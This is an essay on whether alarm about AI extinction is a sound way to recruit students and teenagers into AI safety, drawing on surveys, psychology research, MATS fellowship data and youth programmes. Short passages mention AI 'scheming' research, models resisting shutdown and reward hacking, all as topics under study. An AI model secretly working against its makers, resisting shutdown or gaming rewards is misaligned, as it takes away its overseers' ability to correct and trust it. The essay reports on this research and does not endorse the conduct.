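| Anxiety or worry about the work | 54% |
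| Depression or hopelessness | 29% |
| Fear of death, one's own or other people's | 22% |

The median respondent chose six difficulties from the list, and 45 percent had considered cutting back or leaving, but very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety disorder or major depression. Guilt and an inability to stop working were far more common than dread of death. This fits what Zvi and Sotala said about duty better than it fits the idea that terror paralyses people.

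The survey can't show that the work caused the strain. People who find their work hard may have been more likely to answer, the sample included people working on other causes such as factory farming, and there was no comparison group. Other careers that attract ambitious young people are also stressful. In an international survey of postdoctoral researchers by the journal *Nature*, 51 percent had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. AI safety has some of the same ordinary pressures, including short contracts and fierce competition for places.

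Rodriguez also spoke to a couple of therapists whose clients work on existential risk. In their experience, people often begin with a high, because they have learned something that seems vitally important and that few others know. Later, some live in a mild but constant state of emergency, checking the news compulsively, or swing between frantic work and collapse. Rodriguez said she had felt the early excitement herself. When Greenberg asked where she would set her fear if she could control it with a dial, she said she would turn it down a long way, though not to zero. Her answer fairly addresses organisers who defend alarm as the correct response to the facts, since a student may be right to be afraid and still have far more fear than she can use.

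Some respondents said their anxiety eased once they began working on the problem, and a few complained that the survey gave them no way to report that the work had improved their mental health. This is encouraging for people who get into the field. But a first-year student who hears the warning and is then repeatedly rejected has the fear but not the relief of working on the problem, and the survey didn't reach students like her.

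Students who do find something to do can let it take over their lives. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* is a field-builder's account of a summer residency at Constellation, a Bay Area office that many AI safety organisations share. It mentions people who run their university group as a full-time job and do the bare minimum to stay enrolled. One participant in the residency arrived with good connections, planning to change careers, but burned out quickly and went back to a more conventional path. Long hours didn't seem to be the cause. This person already found it hard to separate work from the rest of life, and in the Bay Area, conversations at lunch, with housemates and at parties kept returning to AI.

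The field-builder notes that recruiters' statistics miss such cases, since someone who takes a job and leaves unhappily after six months still counts as a success. Kairos's figure of about 80 people in full-time roles has this limitation. The field-builder also admits that the evidence is thin and that other intense professions may produce the same patterns. As a start, the field-builder planned a project for the autumn of 2026 to interview people in AI safety about their relationships and, where possible, to interview their parents, partners and old friends. Almost nobody has yet asked the people who knew a recruit beforehand what changed.

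## Do people who join out of fear make good researchers?

An unhappy researcher can do excellent work, so the distress that some recruits describe doesn't show that fear is a bad reason to enter a research field. Critics of fear as a motive usually worry that it impairs thinking, that it doesn't last, that frightened people learn the field's conclusions without the reasons for them, or that alarm attracts the wrong people. Nobody appears to have tested these concerns by comparing AI safety researchers according to why they joined, so the evidence comes from psychology studies of other people, the records of one large fellowship, and researchers' accounts of their own lives.

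### Does fear make people think worse?

Psychologists who study anxiety often measure working memory, the ability to hold several things in mind and work on them at once, for instance by asking people to repeat a list of digits backwards. In 2016 Tim Moran pooled 177 samples, about 22,000 people, and found that more anxious people scored about a third of a standard deviation lower. If that gap separated two groups, a typical anxious person would score below about 63 percent of the calm ones, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. The effect is modest, and correlations like these can't show that anxiety causes the lower scores.

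Laboratory experiments come closer to showing a cause. Grant Shields and colleagues pooled studies in which researchers put volunteers under brief stress, such as having to give a speech. They found small losses in working memory and in the ability to switch between ways of tackling a problem. The second loss seems worse for a researcher, who often has to abandon her first approach. But these experiments last minutes, while a fear that AI will end the world within ten years can come and go for years. The psychologist Michael Eysenck has argued that anxious people often do as well as others by trying harder. If so, a frightened researcher might exhaust herself producing work that looks fine.

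Fear could also bias how researchers interpret what they observe. Transformer quotes a 2025 paper on "scheming", the possibility that an AI system secretly works against its makers. The paper warns that people who worry sincerely about powerful AI "may be naturally prone to over-interpret in favour of 'rogue' AI behaviours". It compares them to the scientists who tried to teach apes language 50 years ago and read too much into the animals' behaviour. A tight-knit group with overlapping authors writes most of the papers that report scheming, so the people best placed to spot an over-interpretation often share the worry behind it.

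The paper treats the danger as serious and calls for stricter experiments because of it. Its warning is the most plausible form of the claim that fear impairs thinking, but it applies to other motives too. A researcher whose career depends on finding scheming has the same temptation to find it, and one whose employer sells the model may be tempted to overlook it.

### Interest, conviction and guilt

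Research on motivation is more mixed on whether fear lasts. Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, sorts people's reasons for doing something by how freely they have chosen them. A student might read a difficult paper about the inside of neural networks because it fascinates her, because she believes the work matters, because she would feel worthless if she stopped, or because her supervisor would drop her otherwise. The theory counts fascination and conviction as chosen motives, and guilt and threats as pressure.

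In 2021 Joshua Howard and colleagues pooled 344 samples, covering more than 220,000 students, to see how students' reasons for studying related to their results. Interest was closely linked to doing well and feeling well, and conviction was especially strongly linked to persistence. Guilt and pride were also linked to persistence, but with more distress. Studying only for rewards or to avoid punishment was not linked to better results or greater persistence, and students who did so felt worse.

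A warning of extinction can produce conviction or guilt, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside. A student who has weighed the argument and thinks the work matters has the kind of motive associated with persistence, however alarming the argument was. A student who feels she is letting humanity down whenever she buys a hot drink may also persist, but she suffers for it. More than half the people in Spencer Greenberg's survey of those working on such causes reported guilt, so the second kind of motive is probably common. The critics are right about pressure, but the research doesn't support a general rule that grave reasons stop motivating people over time.

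The findings on quality favour interest more clearly. In 2014, Christopher Cerasoli and colleagues pooled 40 years of studies covering more than 200,000 people. Intrinsic motivation, meaning enjoyment of the work itself, correlated with performance at between 0.21 and 0.45, or roughly 4 to 20 percent of the differences in performance between people. It better predicted the quality of people's work, while incentives such as pay better predicted the quantity. Fear of extinction differs from an incentive like pay, so the comparison is loose. People also come to enjoy what they are good at, which would produce the same correlation.

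Very strong fear may also make people less likely to persist. One commenter on LessWrong argued that if the gloomiest forecasters are right, researchers can do almost nothing about the outcome, so the sensible response is to leave and do something else worthwhile. The commenter had read about someone who did this. A speaker who recruits someone by convincing her that doom is nearly certain therefore also gives her a reason to quit.

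#### Can urgency turn into interest?

Defenders of alarm can reply that a warning only has to get people started, and some careers have gone roughly this way. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, collects accounts from people now doing work the grantmaker considers important. Marius Hobbhahn was in his first week at university in 2015 when somebody handed him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about how advanced AI could escape human control. He trained in machine learning for years to prepare for safety work, and in 2023 he started Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Adam Kaufman thought from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening if anyone built it. He joined Harvard's reading group, made most of his close friends there, and now works at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. Without the group, he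 says, he would probably have been "more depressed and confused" about what to do.

Neel Nanda's path into AI safety depended less on alarm. He was fairly sure he would go into finance and thought of AI safety as "kind of weird and vague". He then spent a year on three internships, two of which he considers not very useful in themselves, and left feeling that something big was happening and that he could realistically get a job in it. He became committed after he joined Anthropic, found a mentor he admired, and discovered he was suited to studying the inner workings of models. He now leads research on this at Google DeepMind.

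The grantmaker admits to choosing these cases partly for effect. Hobbhahn credits people he looked up to, grants that removed his excuses, and the MATS fellowship. Kaufman credits friends and a conversation in a hot tub at a retreat. Neither says that fear kept him working, though nobody asked them directly. The accounts show that people who first encountered the field through a frightening idea can become productive researchers, and that other people, money and a suitable problem mattered a great deal.

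The survey behind the article, run by Coefficient Giving in 2023, has the same gap. University groups were the most common influence on careers, named by 25 percent of the 329 respondents. Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing was named by 11 percent, more than any other author's. Yudkowsky is among the most pessimistic people in the field, but he also wrote a popular Harry Potter story and many essays on clear thinking, which first drew Nanda in at 14. We therefore can't tell how many people joined out of fear by counting Yudkowsky's readers.

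### Conclusions without reasons

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, has summarised the third worry as "incorrect arguments lead to incorrect beliefs which lead to useless solutions". Suppose a recruit hears that an AI trained with rewards will want reward above everything else, and will therefore try to seize control of whatever gives out the rewards. She believes it and spends a year designing a reward system that no AI could tamper with. Some researchers argue that rewards strengthen whatever behaviour earned them, and needn't produce a system that cares about reward at all. If they're right, she has spent the year on a problem that wasn't going to arise. Her work is useful if they're wrong, but she can't tell which is the case unless she understood the argument that led her to it.

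Shah has said that few people can give an argument for working on extinction risk from AI that he doesn't find obviously flawed. This is one expert's opinion, and some of the flaws he sees will be differences in assumptions, since alignment researchers disagree so much. Still, he works on the problem himself and doesn't want to dismiss it.

Fear could plausibly make students more likely to accept weak arguments, because a frightened student wants to know what to do and may have little patience for examining the premises. But people also pick up weak arguments without being frightened. One computer science student writes that they and many classmates applied to their university's AI safety club simply because it had "AI" in the name. Conversations with older members gave the student the confidence to join SPAR, the part-time research programme, and to help run the club's courses. The student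 has since come to think a case can be made that if anyone built autonomous AGI, the collapse of society and perhaps extinction would be inevitable, because any goal gives a system a reason to prevent its own shutdown. Organisers who worry about bad arguments in the field cite this one, stated with such certainty, as an example.

#### An argument about MATS

The best-informed dispute over whether recruits understand the reasons for AI safety work is about MATS, a research fellowship. In a comment on *AI safety undervalues founders*, a critic who hires for Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, wrote that half the fellows finishing the programme couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS and wrote the post, thinks this is false, though he agrees that the average fellow now spends much more time on machine learning experiments and less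 on reading about strategy than three years earlier. He thinks the change is good. MATS has tried strategy workshops and reading groups several times, but few fellows took part.

A participant who attended MATS twice, in its fourth and eighth rounds, took a middle position. They said some people in the eighth round weren't particularly concerned about existential risk and seemed never to have thought about it, but most were very concerned, and a significant minority had pre-ordered Yudkowsky's new book. The participant suggested testing applicants without internet access on questions such as why training a system by trial and error could make it seek power.

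The MATS fellows whom the critic accuses of not knowing the reasons are the ones who aren't worried. The critic thinks the early cohorts were better, and most fellows in those cohorts had been thinking about the danger for years. Concern and understanding therefore seem to go together at MATS, which is the reverse of what Shah's chain might lead us to expect of frightened recruits. This is probably because someone who has worried about a problem since school has had years to read about it, whereas a student who became frightened at a retreat last month has not.

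Kidd and the critic also disagree about whether a researcher needs to understand the reasons for the work. Kidd says that most mentors now want people who can carry out experiments well, and thinks that they can learn to judge what to work on later, on the job. This is reasonable for a junior researcher with a good mentor, because the mentor has chosen the problem. The critic replies that many good mentors don't know which problems matter most for the field either. In that case the junior researcher can't learn this from the mentor, and Shah's chain applies one step further back, to the mentor.

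MATS tried to guard against this in 2023. A month into the programme, fellows had to submit a plan that named the danger their project addressed and explained how the work would reduce it. Staff also told them to "download but don't defer", meaning to learn their mentor's view thoroughly without adopting it on trust.

### Who answers an alarm?

Critics expect alarm to attract people like Bob, a character Hawking invented, who wants somebody to tell him what to do. Kidd believes almost the opposite. In his experience, the people most attuned to catastrophe tend to be sceptical, risk-averse and drawn to theory, which makes them poor at founding organisations. He admits that he has little evidence for his opinions, and Hawking had little for Bob. The critic from Lightcone challenged Kidd's view by asking whether the central examples of founders in AI safety aren't the people who started OpenAI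 and Anthropic. If they are, concern about catastrophe has attracted some very bold people, though some of them went into work that other safety advocates do not welcome.

A mentor at MATS doubted that caring about existential risk was the right thing to look for in applicants. The mentor preferred people with a deep desire to understand how intelligence works, and thought concern about risk was sometimes a sign of that desire but shouldn't be mistaken for it. Many of the projects shown at the latest round seemed shallow to the mentor. However, someone who had been on the programme twice suggested that the website should say outright that AI could kill everyone, hoping this would put off applicants who want MATS on their CV as a route to a doctorate or a well-paid job at an AI company. On this view, recruits who don't join out of fear often join out of ambition, and curiosity is a rarer motive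 than either.

#### What the fellowships select for

Before someone becomes a paid researcher, a programme has usually chosen them from a large pool of applicants. In 2023 MATS described its ideal applicant as someone with technical research experience, a basic knowledge of alignment, and a strong wish to reduce catastrophic risk. In 2026 MATS stressed "strong reasoning and research potential", including in people who had never worked on machine learning. For summer 2026 about 2,200 people applied and about 120 received offers. For applicants who wanted to run experiments, half of the main score came from research skills, 35 percent from technical ability, 15 percent from soft skills, and none from motivation.

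In the one test of their outlook, applicants ranked several risks from AI, and software scored how closely their ranking matched a reference list. In MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, 15.1 percent of applicants in the top fifth on this test were later ranked by at least one mentor, compared with 3.8 percent in the bottom fifth. The number of kinds of AI safety activity that applicants had taken part in barely predicted whether a mentor would rank them. The test measures agreement with MATS about which risks matter, so a calm person could score highly on it, as could a student who had absorbed a club's opinions without the reasons.

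MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares applications with the marks that mentors later gave. In two of the three rounds, reviewers had scored applicants for "AI safety motivation", along with research independence, publications and technical skill. All the application features together accounted for 34 percent of the differences between mentors' marks in one round and 26 percent in the other, and these figures are probably too high because each round had fewer than 70 fellows. The analysis identifies research independence as a meaningful predictor in both rounds, but doesn't identify motivation as one. This is mildly surprising, because one of the four things mentors marked was commitment to the mission, which should have favoured people who had sounded committed in their applications.

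MATS (2026) also found that fellows' average mark stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from the sixth round to the ninth, which suggests that quality did not fall steadily. But the mentors changed over that time, and each mentor's four marks mostly reflected one overall impression, so fellows could have become better at experiments and worse at explaining the danger without changing the average. MATS (2026) concludes that the pool of applicants limits quality more than the method of choosing from it does. If that's right, recruiting matters a good deal, because clubs and videos help determine who applies.

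Student groups know even less about whom to pick. According to *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*, a club that interviewed and scored applicants to its introductory course found no evidence after two years that the scores predicted who became engaged. It then admitted everyone it interviewed.

### Where the fellows go

In its summer 2026 advertisement, MATS counted 446 people who had completed the fellowship over four years. About 80 percent of alumni now work directly on AI safety or security, and about a tenth have co-founded organisations. Alumni have co-written more than 150 papers. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that 203 of the 295 alumni from the fifth to eighth rounds had published at least one paper after the programme. Only 12 of the 87 from the ninth round had, but they had finished only about six months earlier.

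Alumni's own estimates of what the fellowship did for them are less dependable. MATS's 2025 survey covers the 123 people who chose to answer, and its table and commentary give different figures for how many of them work in AI safety. In an earlier MATS survey, 10 percent said the fellowship had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 8 percent said it had made the publication much better.

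These are impressive results for a young programme, but they don't show whether frightened people do well, because MATS doesn't break them down by motive. The fellowship also mostly takes people who were already good. In 2023 only a tenth of fellows were undergraduates, and the typical fellow was studying for a master's or doctorate in a technical subject.

Some recruits go on to make AI more powerful instead. Convincing someone that AI will soon be enormously powerful gives them a reason to build it as well as to fear it. One person who helped recruit at workshops for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, between 2018 and 2020 says their clearest effect was on a participant who began with little interest in AI safety. By the end the participant had decided to work on it, but a few months later they left a job outside machine learning to improve AI's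 capabilities at OpenAI. Kidd estimates that about 2 percent of MATS alumni do such work at leading AI companies. A separate review of 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships put the share working at these companies outside the safety teams at about 4.5 percent. These shares are small, but they leave out students who never reached a fellowship.

A late or casual start doesn't seem to rule people out either. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* advises organisers to concentrate on graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute within two or three years. A reader replied that newcomers have often produced some of the field's best research, and that undergraduates may be the better choice over two years. The reader gave no examples, but the claim is plausible because the field is young and there is less to learn before reaching the limits of what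 is known. If it is true, groups have less reason to hurry only the most committed students along, because a curious beginner may overtake them.

### Do more researchers help?

Recruiting by alarm makes most sense if adding people speeds up progress. Nate Soares, who wants speakers to be blunt about extinction, doubts that it does in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. He says that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large wouldn't finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each new person with the vision to lead research goes off in a new direction without speeding up the others. He thinks one such leader might work twice as fast with good support staff and one or two like-minded colleagues.

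He illustrates this with a deliberately simple model in which every leader's approach would succeed, but only after 30 years of study. A second leader who starts later on a different approach finishes later, so adding a hundred of them doesn't produce a solution any sooner. In reality some approaches take less time than others, and having more people try different ones makes it more likely that someone is working on a faster one. But if even the fastest approach takes 15 years, no amount of recruiting will produce an answer in five.

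One reply is that a field should explore many paths at once when nobody knows which one works. One reader compared this to drawing numbers from a distribution in which a few are enormous, and keeping the largest. In a simulation, the reader found that the expected largest number grew roughly in proportion to how many were drawn. This depends on how extreme the distribution is. With a somewhat milder one, doubling the best result takes four times as many researchers. The reader accepted Soares's point that each attempt may need a minimum time, however many attempts there are.

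MATS agrees with the reader and says it has tried since 2022 to let the field explore in parallel as far as the supply of mentors allows. It also grants that slower, more careful work would make sense if there were more time.

Much of the field does other work, however. *Building the field of AI safety* estimates that the number of people working full time to reduce risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. *PSA*, by two people who work on AI safety but not on alignment, argues that surprisingly few people in the field are directly trying to align a superintelligence. Other work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or drafting rules, is much easier to divide among many people, since ten can test more models than one. Soares's argument is therefore strong against recruiting hundreds of students to solve alignment, but much weaker against recruiting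 them to AI safety in general.

Alignment also seems to need students who have ideas of their own and the patience to follow them for years. The mentor who wanted people fascinated by intelligence pointed out that fellows' careers benefit from projects they can show quickly, even when mentors want them to think slowly. That mentor spent a 2017 internship mostly sitting and thinking, produced a few blog posts, and now looks for fellows who would be happy to do the same "without feeling much internal pressure". A student who believes that everyone may be dead in five years will find it hard to work that way.

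Recruiting large numbers of people also has practical limits. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and heard that many talented juniors were entering the field but that organisations lacked senior people to supervise them. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, who expects AI to outdo top human experts by 2028, would already spend less on reaching beginners because they may not be ready in time. Another replied that useful work doesn't take five years of training, especially with help from AI models, and that very little of the good that people do in AI safety comes from their research anyway.

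### The comparison nobody has made

To settle the question, a study would have to record people's motives before anyone selected them. Interviews with successful researchers include only people who stayed, and their memories of why they joined will have adjusted to how things turned out. MATS could ask all 2,200 applicants, on a page that reviewers never see, because applicants who think their answers count will write what they expect the programme to want. It should ask how likely they think a catastrophe is separately from how frightened they feel, since someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred may be more frightened than someone who puts it at one in five. It should also ask about curiosity, guilt, friends in the field, and money, since most people will have several reasons at once.

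The study needs to follow rejected applicants as well as successful ones. Suppose a programme takes people who are either very skilled or very committed. Among those it admits, the committed will look less skilled on average, even if skill and commitment are unrelated among applicants. A researcher who studied only the fellows might then conclude that fear makes people bad at research, when the admissions process had created the pattern.

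A study of MATS fellows could include enough people to detect even a weak link between fear and research quality. MATS's existing analysis had 55 to 67 fellows in each round, and a study of that size would have a good chance of detecting a link only if it were fairly strong, with a correlation of about 0.35. If the link were only as strong as the one between anxiety and working memory, about 0.16, the study would need nearly 300 people. MATS now runs three rounds a year, which together include roughly that many fellows or more.

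The study would record whether each person was still in the field after one, three and five years, and what they had produced. Judges who don't know why each person joined should rate the work, because counting papers rewards quick projects. The study should also test whether people can explain the case for the danger and the best case against it, to see if Shah's chain holds. It should ask about motives again each time, because defenders of alarm would count someone who joined out of fear but now works mainly out of interest as a success.

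Comparing frightened applicants with curious ones wouldn't show what a group's choice of message does, since they differ in many other ways. To find that out, groups would have to randomly send some students an alarming invitation with checkable claims and others a plain one, then see years later who was doing good work. Few students get that far, so many groups would have to take part, and Kairos is the obvious body to organise it. An easier first step would be for Coefficient Giving, which surveyed people about their careers in 2020 and 2023, to ask in its next survey how frightened they were when they joined, and to try to reach some of those who left.

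## What do recruiters owe to minors and first-year students?

Some people first learn about AI safety before university, through online courses, prizes and summer camps for teenagers. These programmes mostly teach the dangers of AI alongside other subjects, so they are less alarming than a video about an AI attempting murder. But students spend days or weeks in them while still choosing what to study, and many are minors. Schools, universities and armies already have rules for approaching people of that age, and AI safety recruiters could adopt some of those rules.

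### Courses, camps and scholarships

| Programme | Ages | Format | Money | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf | 15–19 | Five weeks online | Sliding fees, free if needed | One course in four |
| Non-Trivial | 14–20, before university | Eight-week online project | Free; $500 each at launch, plus prizes | One of several fields for projects |
| ESPR | 16–19 | Ten days, residential | Free, with help for travel | One topic among many |
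| PAIR | 16–21 | Ten days, residential | Free, with help for travel | Main subject |
| Atlas Fellowship (closed 2023) | 13–19 | Eleven days, residential | Free, plus a $10,000 scholarship | Special focus in its last year |

Leaf, a nonprofit that until recently took only students in Britain, publishes the most about its results. According to *Leaf's Winter 2026 Cohort*, 3,901 teenagers applied, 368 took part and 87 percent of participants earned a certificate. Leaf's *Exceptional courses for exceptional students* describes its AI course as being about steering AI to benefit humanity. In 2024, Leaf told British schools in *Dilemmas and dangers in AI* that pupils who took the course could go on to get regular calls to help them make a long-term career plan, online work experience at a nonprofit, and up to £1,000 for a project. Pupils had to apply for these or earn them.

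Leaf hopes to change students' plans and checks whether it has. On a scale from 1 to 10, students in the winter cohort rated the change in their career plans at 5.1 on average, and 82.5 percent said their views about the world's most pressing problems had shifted. Many said they had discovered careers in AI safety, biosecurity, policy or animal welfare that they hadn't known existed. These figures aren't evidence of pressure, because a good teacher also changes what pupils think is important.

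Leaf's application form invites applicants to subscribe to newsletters, and in winter 2026 it produced about 7,000 subscriptions for six partner organisations, nearly two per applicant. *Leaf's Winter 2026 Cohort* estimates that these were worth $32,000 to $75,000 to the partners. The partners include 80,000 Hours, the Center for AI Safety and Rational Animations, which made the extinction video with ControlAI. A 15-year-old who applies for the mathematics course and doesn't get in may go on receiving warnings about AI. She chose to subscribe, but the same form decides whether she gets a place, and she might well think that saying yes would help. Leaf could avoid this by inviting applicants to subscribe after it has made its decision.

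The same American nonprofit now houses Leaf and Non-Trivial, which run separate programmes. Non-Trivial is more explicit about existential risk. Its job notice, *Two positions at Non-Trivial*, gave its mission as building a community to solve the world's most pressing problems, "which we believe are currently existential risks like advanced AI". McIntyre, in *Non-Trivial Fellowship*, offered pre-university students $500 each and up to $30,000 in prizes for the best projects. Students choose their own topics. The programme aims to reach them before "option-constraining decisions" such as what to study at university, according to *2024 review, 2025 plans, and funding gap for Non-Trivial*. That is a good reason to talk to teenagers about careers, but it also means bad advice can do them more harm, since a pupil in England who drops physics at 16 will struggle to take it up again.

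FABRIC, a nonprofit in Prague, runs two of the camps. The European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR) teaches reasoning and decision-making, and the Program on AI and Reasoning (PAIR) focuses on AI and the mind. Each brings about 30 students and a dozen staff to a sixteenth-century country house in Somerset. ESPR's *FAQ* lists AI alongside cryptography, game theory and communication skills, and neither camp advertises itself with warnings of extinction. But ESPR says that its classes are optional and that former students usually value the other people and the atmosphere more. *Apply to ESPR and PAIR 2026* lists "What's stopping you?" and "Why do you believe what you believe, and when did it start?" among the themes students have liked. So a parent who reads the list of classes learns little about what is likely to influence a child there. Former students do recommend ESPR, and Homerton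 College's *European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR)* includes praise from several at Cambridge.

The Atlas Fellowship offered much more money. *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* announced $50,000 scholarships and a free summer programme for about 100 students aged 14 to 19. The scholarship later fell to $10,000 and the minimum age to 13. EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship* records $5 million each from Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund, the charitable arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. The programme covered markets and personal growth as well as existential risk. In Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023), a co-founder said that funding had become scarcer and the programme had achieved less than he had hoped. He and other staff also thought they would do more good working on AI safety themselves.

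A sum like that can change a family's plans, and a 14-year-old who receives it from people she admires may find it hard to tell them they are wrong. She is freer to disagree if she keeps the scholarship whatever she says or does at the camp than if it depends on the staff's opinion of her.

#### What parents know

Parents often hear about these programmes from their children. In *Leaf courses* (CharlieSierraAgain, 2025), a parent asked users of Mumsnet, a British parenting forum, whether Leaf was legitimate. One user found that an effective altruism fund supported it. A former admissions tutor disliked Leaf's talk of changing "the course of history", saying that even exceptional young people can help save lives only in peripheral ways.

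Parents with direct experience were calmer. One said their daughter had enjoyed the discussions on the history course, which heavily promoted effective altruism, but had mostly ignored the promotion because she was busy with her GCSEs. Another parent's son had applied before telling anyone at home. That parent knew about the movement and had doubts about it, but thought the boy was too pragmatic to get carried away.

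Leaf itself could have told parents more. In 2023 it advertised two programmes to "smart, curious, and ambitiously altruistic" teenagers. According to The Nonlinear Library (2023), which turns EA Forum posts into audio, the programmes' pages did not discuss effective altruism. A history course doesn't need to open with an account of its funders, but if one sentence had named the movement and said that the course would present its ideas, parents would not have had to rely on an internet forum.

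In PAIR's *FAQs*, FABRIC promises parents that staff will meet minors at the airport and that the team includes people with certificates in first aid and crisis intervention, and invites them to raise any concerns. Most parents ask about these things first. They might also want to know whether the staff expect AI to end the world, and how they talk about it with students late at night.

### Is school a good time to recruit?

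By 2020 many people in effective altruism had given up on outreach in schools. Students for High-Impact Charity, one of the main projects, had announced in March 2019 that it would suspend its outreach (*Effective altruism outreach in schools*, EA Forum). Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thought this pessimism premature. In *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers* (2020), he argued that the failed projects had shown a small amount of material to fairly ordinary classes, and that doing the same with a few hundred random university students would be disappointing too. University groups succeed, he argued, by picking from thousands of students and working with them for months. Only two camps had tried anything similar with pupils: ESPR and SPARC, the American camp it was modelled on. Shlegeris knew a decent number of their former students who had gone on to promising work.

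Some of Shlegeris's reasons for recruiting young people concern the student's own good. She has free time before university, can practise thinking well for longer, and can choose a degree with more information. Another reason concerns only the recruiter. Shlegeris thought young people might be easier to convert because they have "lower standards for whether someone is knowledgeable or interesting". His critics worry about much the same thing. Several readers disliked the word "convert", and one who works with young people strongly agreed. Shlegeris replied that it was standard marketing language.

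He also listed drawbacks. Teenagers might feel cut off from their classmates, do worse in exams that now seem pointless, or stop doing mathematics for fun because AI safety seems more important. He suspected that they would be more vulnerable than adults to the disorientation Anna Salamon described. They also take longer to become useful. If a year's work is worth 10 percent less for each year it is delayed, someone recruited four years earlier than a university student is worth about 66 percent as much. Recruiting at school would then have to cost about a third less to be equally worthwhile.

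Short timelines lower that figure, to 24 percent at a discount of 30 percent a year. A recruiter who believes that AI will replace human researchers within five years has almost no reason to recruit a 14-year-old as a researcher, because she will still be a student then. He may still think she should know about the danger, but he can tell her about it without trying to influence her career.

#### What the survey showed

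At a small workshop that Shlegeris ran for people new to this work, about two-thirds raised their hands when he asked who had heard of effective altruism before turning 18. Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, replied with figures from the movement's 2019 survey. The most committed respondents had first heard of it at a median age of 22. Commitment peaked among those who got involved at about 20. People who joined at 17 were roughly as committed as those who joined at 22 or 23. Those who joined at 15 or 16 were somewhat less committed, but there were few of them.

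The survey therefore provides no evidence that recruiting at school works better than recruiting at university. It also measures commitment to a movement, which might be the wrong thing to want from a 15-year-old. Todd added that the best advice for pupils, such as taking quantitative subjects and doing interesting projects, was already common knowledge.

#### Are teenagers too easy to influence?

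One commenter found recruiting school pupils more ethically questionable than recruiting students, because pupils are more impressionable, especially around older people they respect. The commenter admitted that this also applied to students and that any line would be arbitrary. They had attended ESPR at 17 and called it incredibly positive, but knew others who had fared badly, more because of the rationality teaching than effective altruism.

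Another reader asked whether this mattered, since teenagers will absorb somebody's values anyway. Two people objected that effective altruism demands more of a person's whole life than most outlooks do, and that few teenagers meet such strong, deliberate persuasion by default. The first point is the better one, since a football club doesn't ask teenagers to choose careers that serve its needs. The second seems too quick, because advertisers, churches and football clubs all try hard to win teenagers.

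Some people in the movement would set the minimum age higher. One dislikes any targeting of people under 20, which would rule out most first-year students. They think good ideas shouldn't need a naive audience, and that people so far from a career have plenty of time to lose interest. Yet they discovered effective altruism in their early twenties and wish they had heard of it as a teenager. The two views are compatible if a curious 16-year-old can easily find the material but nobody seeks her out.

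*The Road You Might Want To Take* raises a concern about a subtler influence, "passive prescriptivism", in which a programme's outlook replaces a student's own even though nobody tells her what to think. It names Leaf and Non-Trivial as the main programmes of this type and acknowledges that much of its evidence is anecdotal.

Many participants are happy with these programs. A winner of Non-Trivial's top prize, whose team wrote a policy for protecting AI companies from theft, had been considering cybersecurity and finance. The student now planned to work on AI safety, "or whatever's high impact while still being fun", and had gained confidence and friends. An Atlas fellow helped write a proposal for an international agency to verify AI. But these accounts come from a reply to a recruiter's job notice and from a recruiter's own website. One of Shlegeris's commenters also cautioned that good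 pupils put a lot of effort into making authority figures like them, so they may enthusiastically praise ideas they don't hold very strongly.

In 2023, Leaf ran a week-long residential programme and, three months later, compared the teenagers it had accepted with those it had narrowly rejected. This is better evidence than praise from participants. By its own account, Leaf found some positive changes but fewer than it had hoped for, given the cost, and it stopped running residentials. The result should reassure anyone who fears that a week with enthusiasts will transform a teenager, though an average can hide a large change in one student.

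There is less evidence of distress. Leaf noted a few signs that teenagers felt overwhelmed by an earlier programme, and its appeal for money on Manifund listed "No major disasters!" among its achievements. In 2026 Non-Trivial received no reports of harm through its feedback forms, including the anonymous one. Feedback at the end of a course can't detect the guilt or exhaustion that, according to adults in the field, can follow an early high months later. Programmes would learn more by sending former students a short message a year afterwards, asking how they sleep as well as what they study.

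### A course for 15-year-olds

One teacher, who ran an after-school course for a few bright pupils, planned readings to draw clever 15- and 16-year-olds into alignment research. The teacher had noticed that people who learn machine learning first tend to fall in love with it and put off safety. To prevent this, the readings would teach the dangers first. They would also leave out most current techniques, which would be out of date by the time a reader finished university.

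One reader thought the plan presented AI safety as the field's gloomiest researchers see it, with every problem hard and nobody making progress. Another said that pupils would leave with many beliefs and almost no skills, and would see this as indoctrination. The teacher answered that the readings would include many caveats and mention smart people who disagree, and resolved to do more of this.

Adding caveats to a warning helps less than letting pupils experiment first would. A pupil who has trained a small program to play a game, and has seen it score points in a way nobody intended, can ask whether a larger system would do the same instead of taking the teacher's word for the danger. The comparison with a vaccine is also troubling, because the warning would prepare pupils to resist enthusiasm about AI before they had heard anyone make the case for it.

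### What went wrong at ESPR in 2017

Recruiters who invite minors to stay with them also owe them physical safety. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) helped to run ESPR in 2017 and let a man assist there even though many of its staff already found him manipulative and dismissive of ordinary ethics. According to CFAR's statement, he wanted to invite a student who was a minor to leave early and go with him to Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert. He persuaded a CFAR employee to ask the camp's director for permission, and invited the student. Other staff stepped in to prevent it, and by then the student had decided not to go. The student doesn't believe the episode did any harm.

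In 2018 people publicly accused the man of abusing his partners. CFAR considered the accusations credible and told ESPR's students and their parents about them. It had kept him away from youth programmes after 2017 but had not barred him from all its events, which it now regards as a mistake. A few months before the public accusations, CFAR's complaints panel had advised against banning him, in a report that largely repeated his own account of himself.

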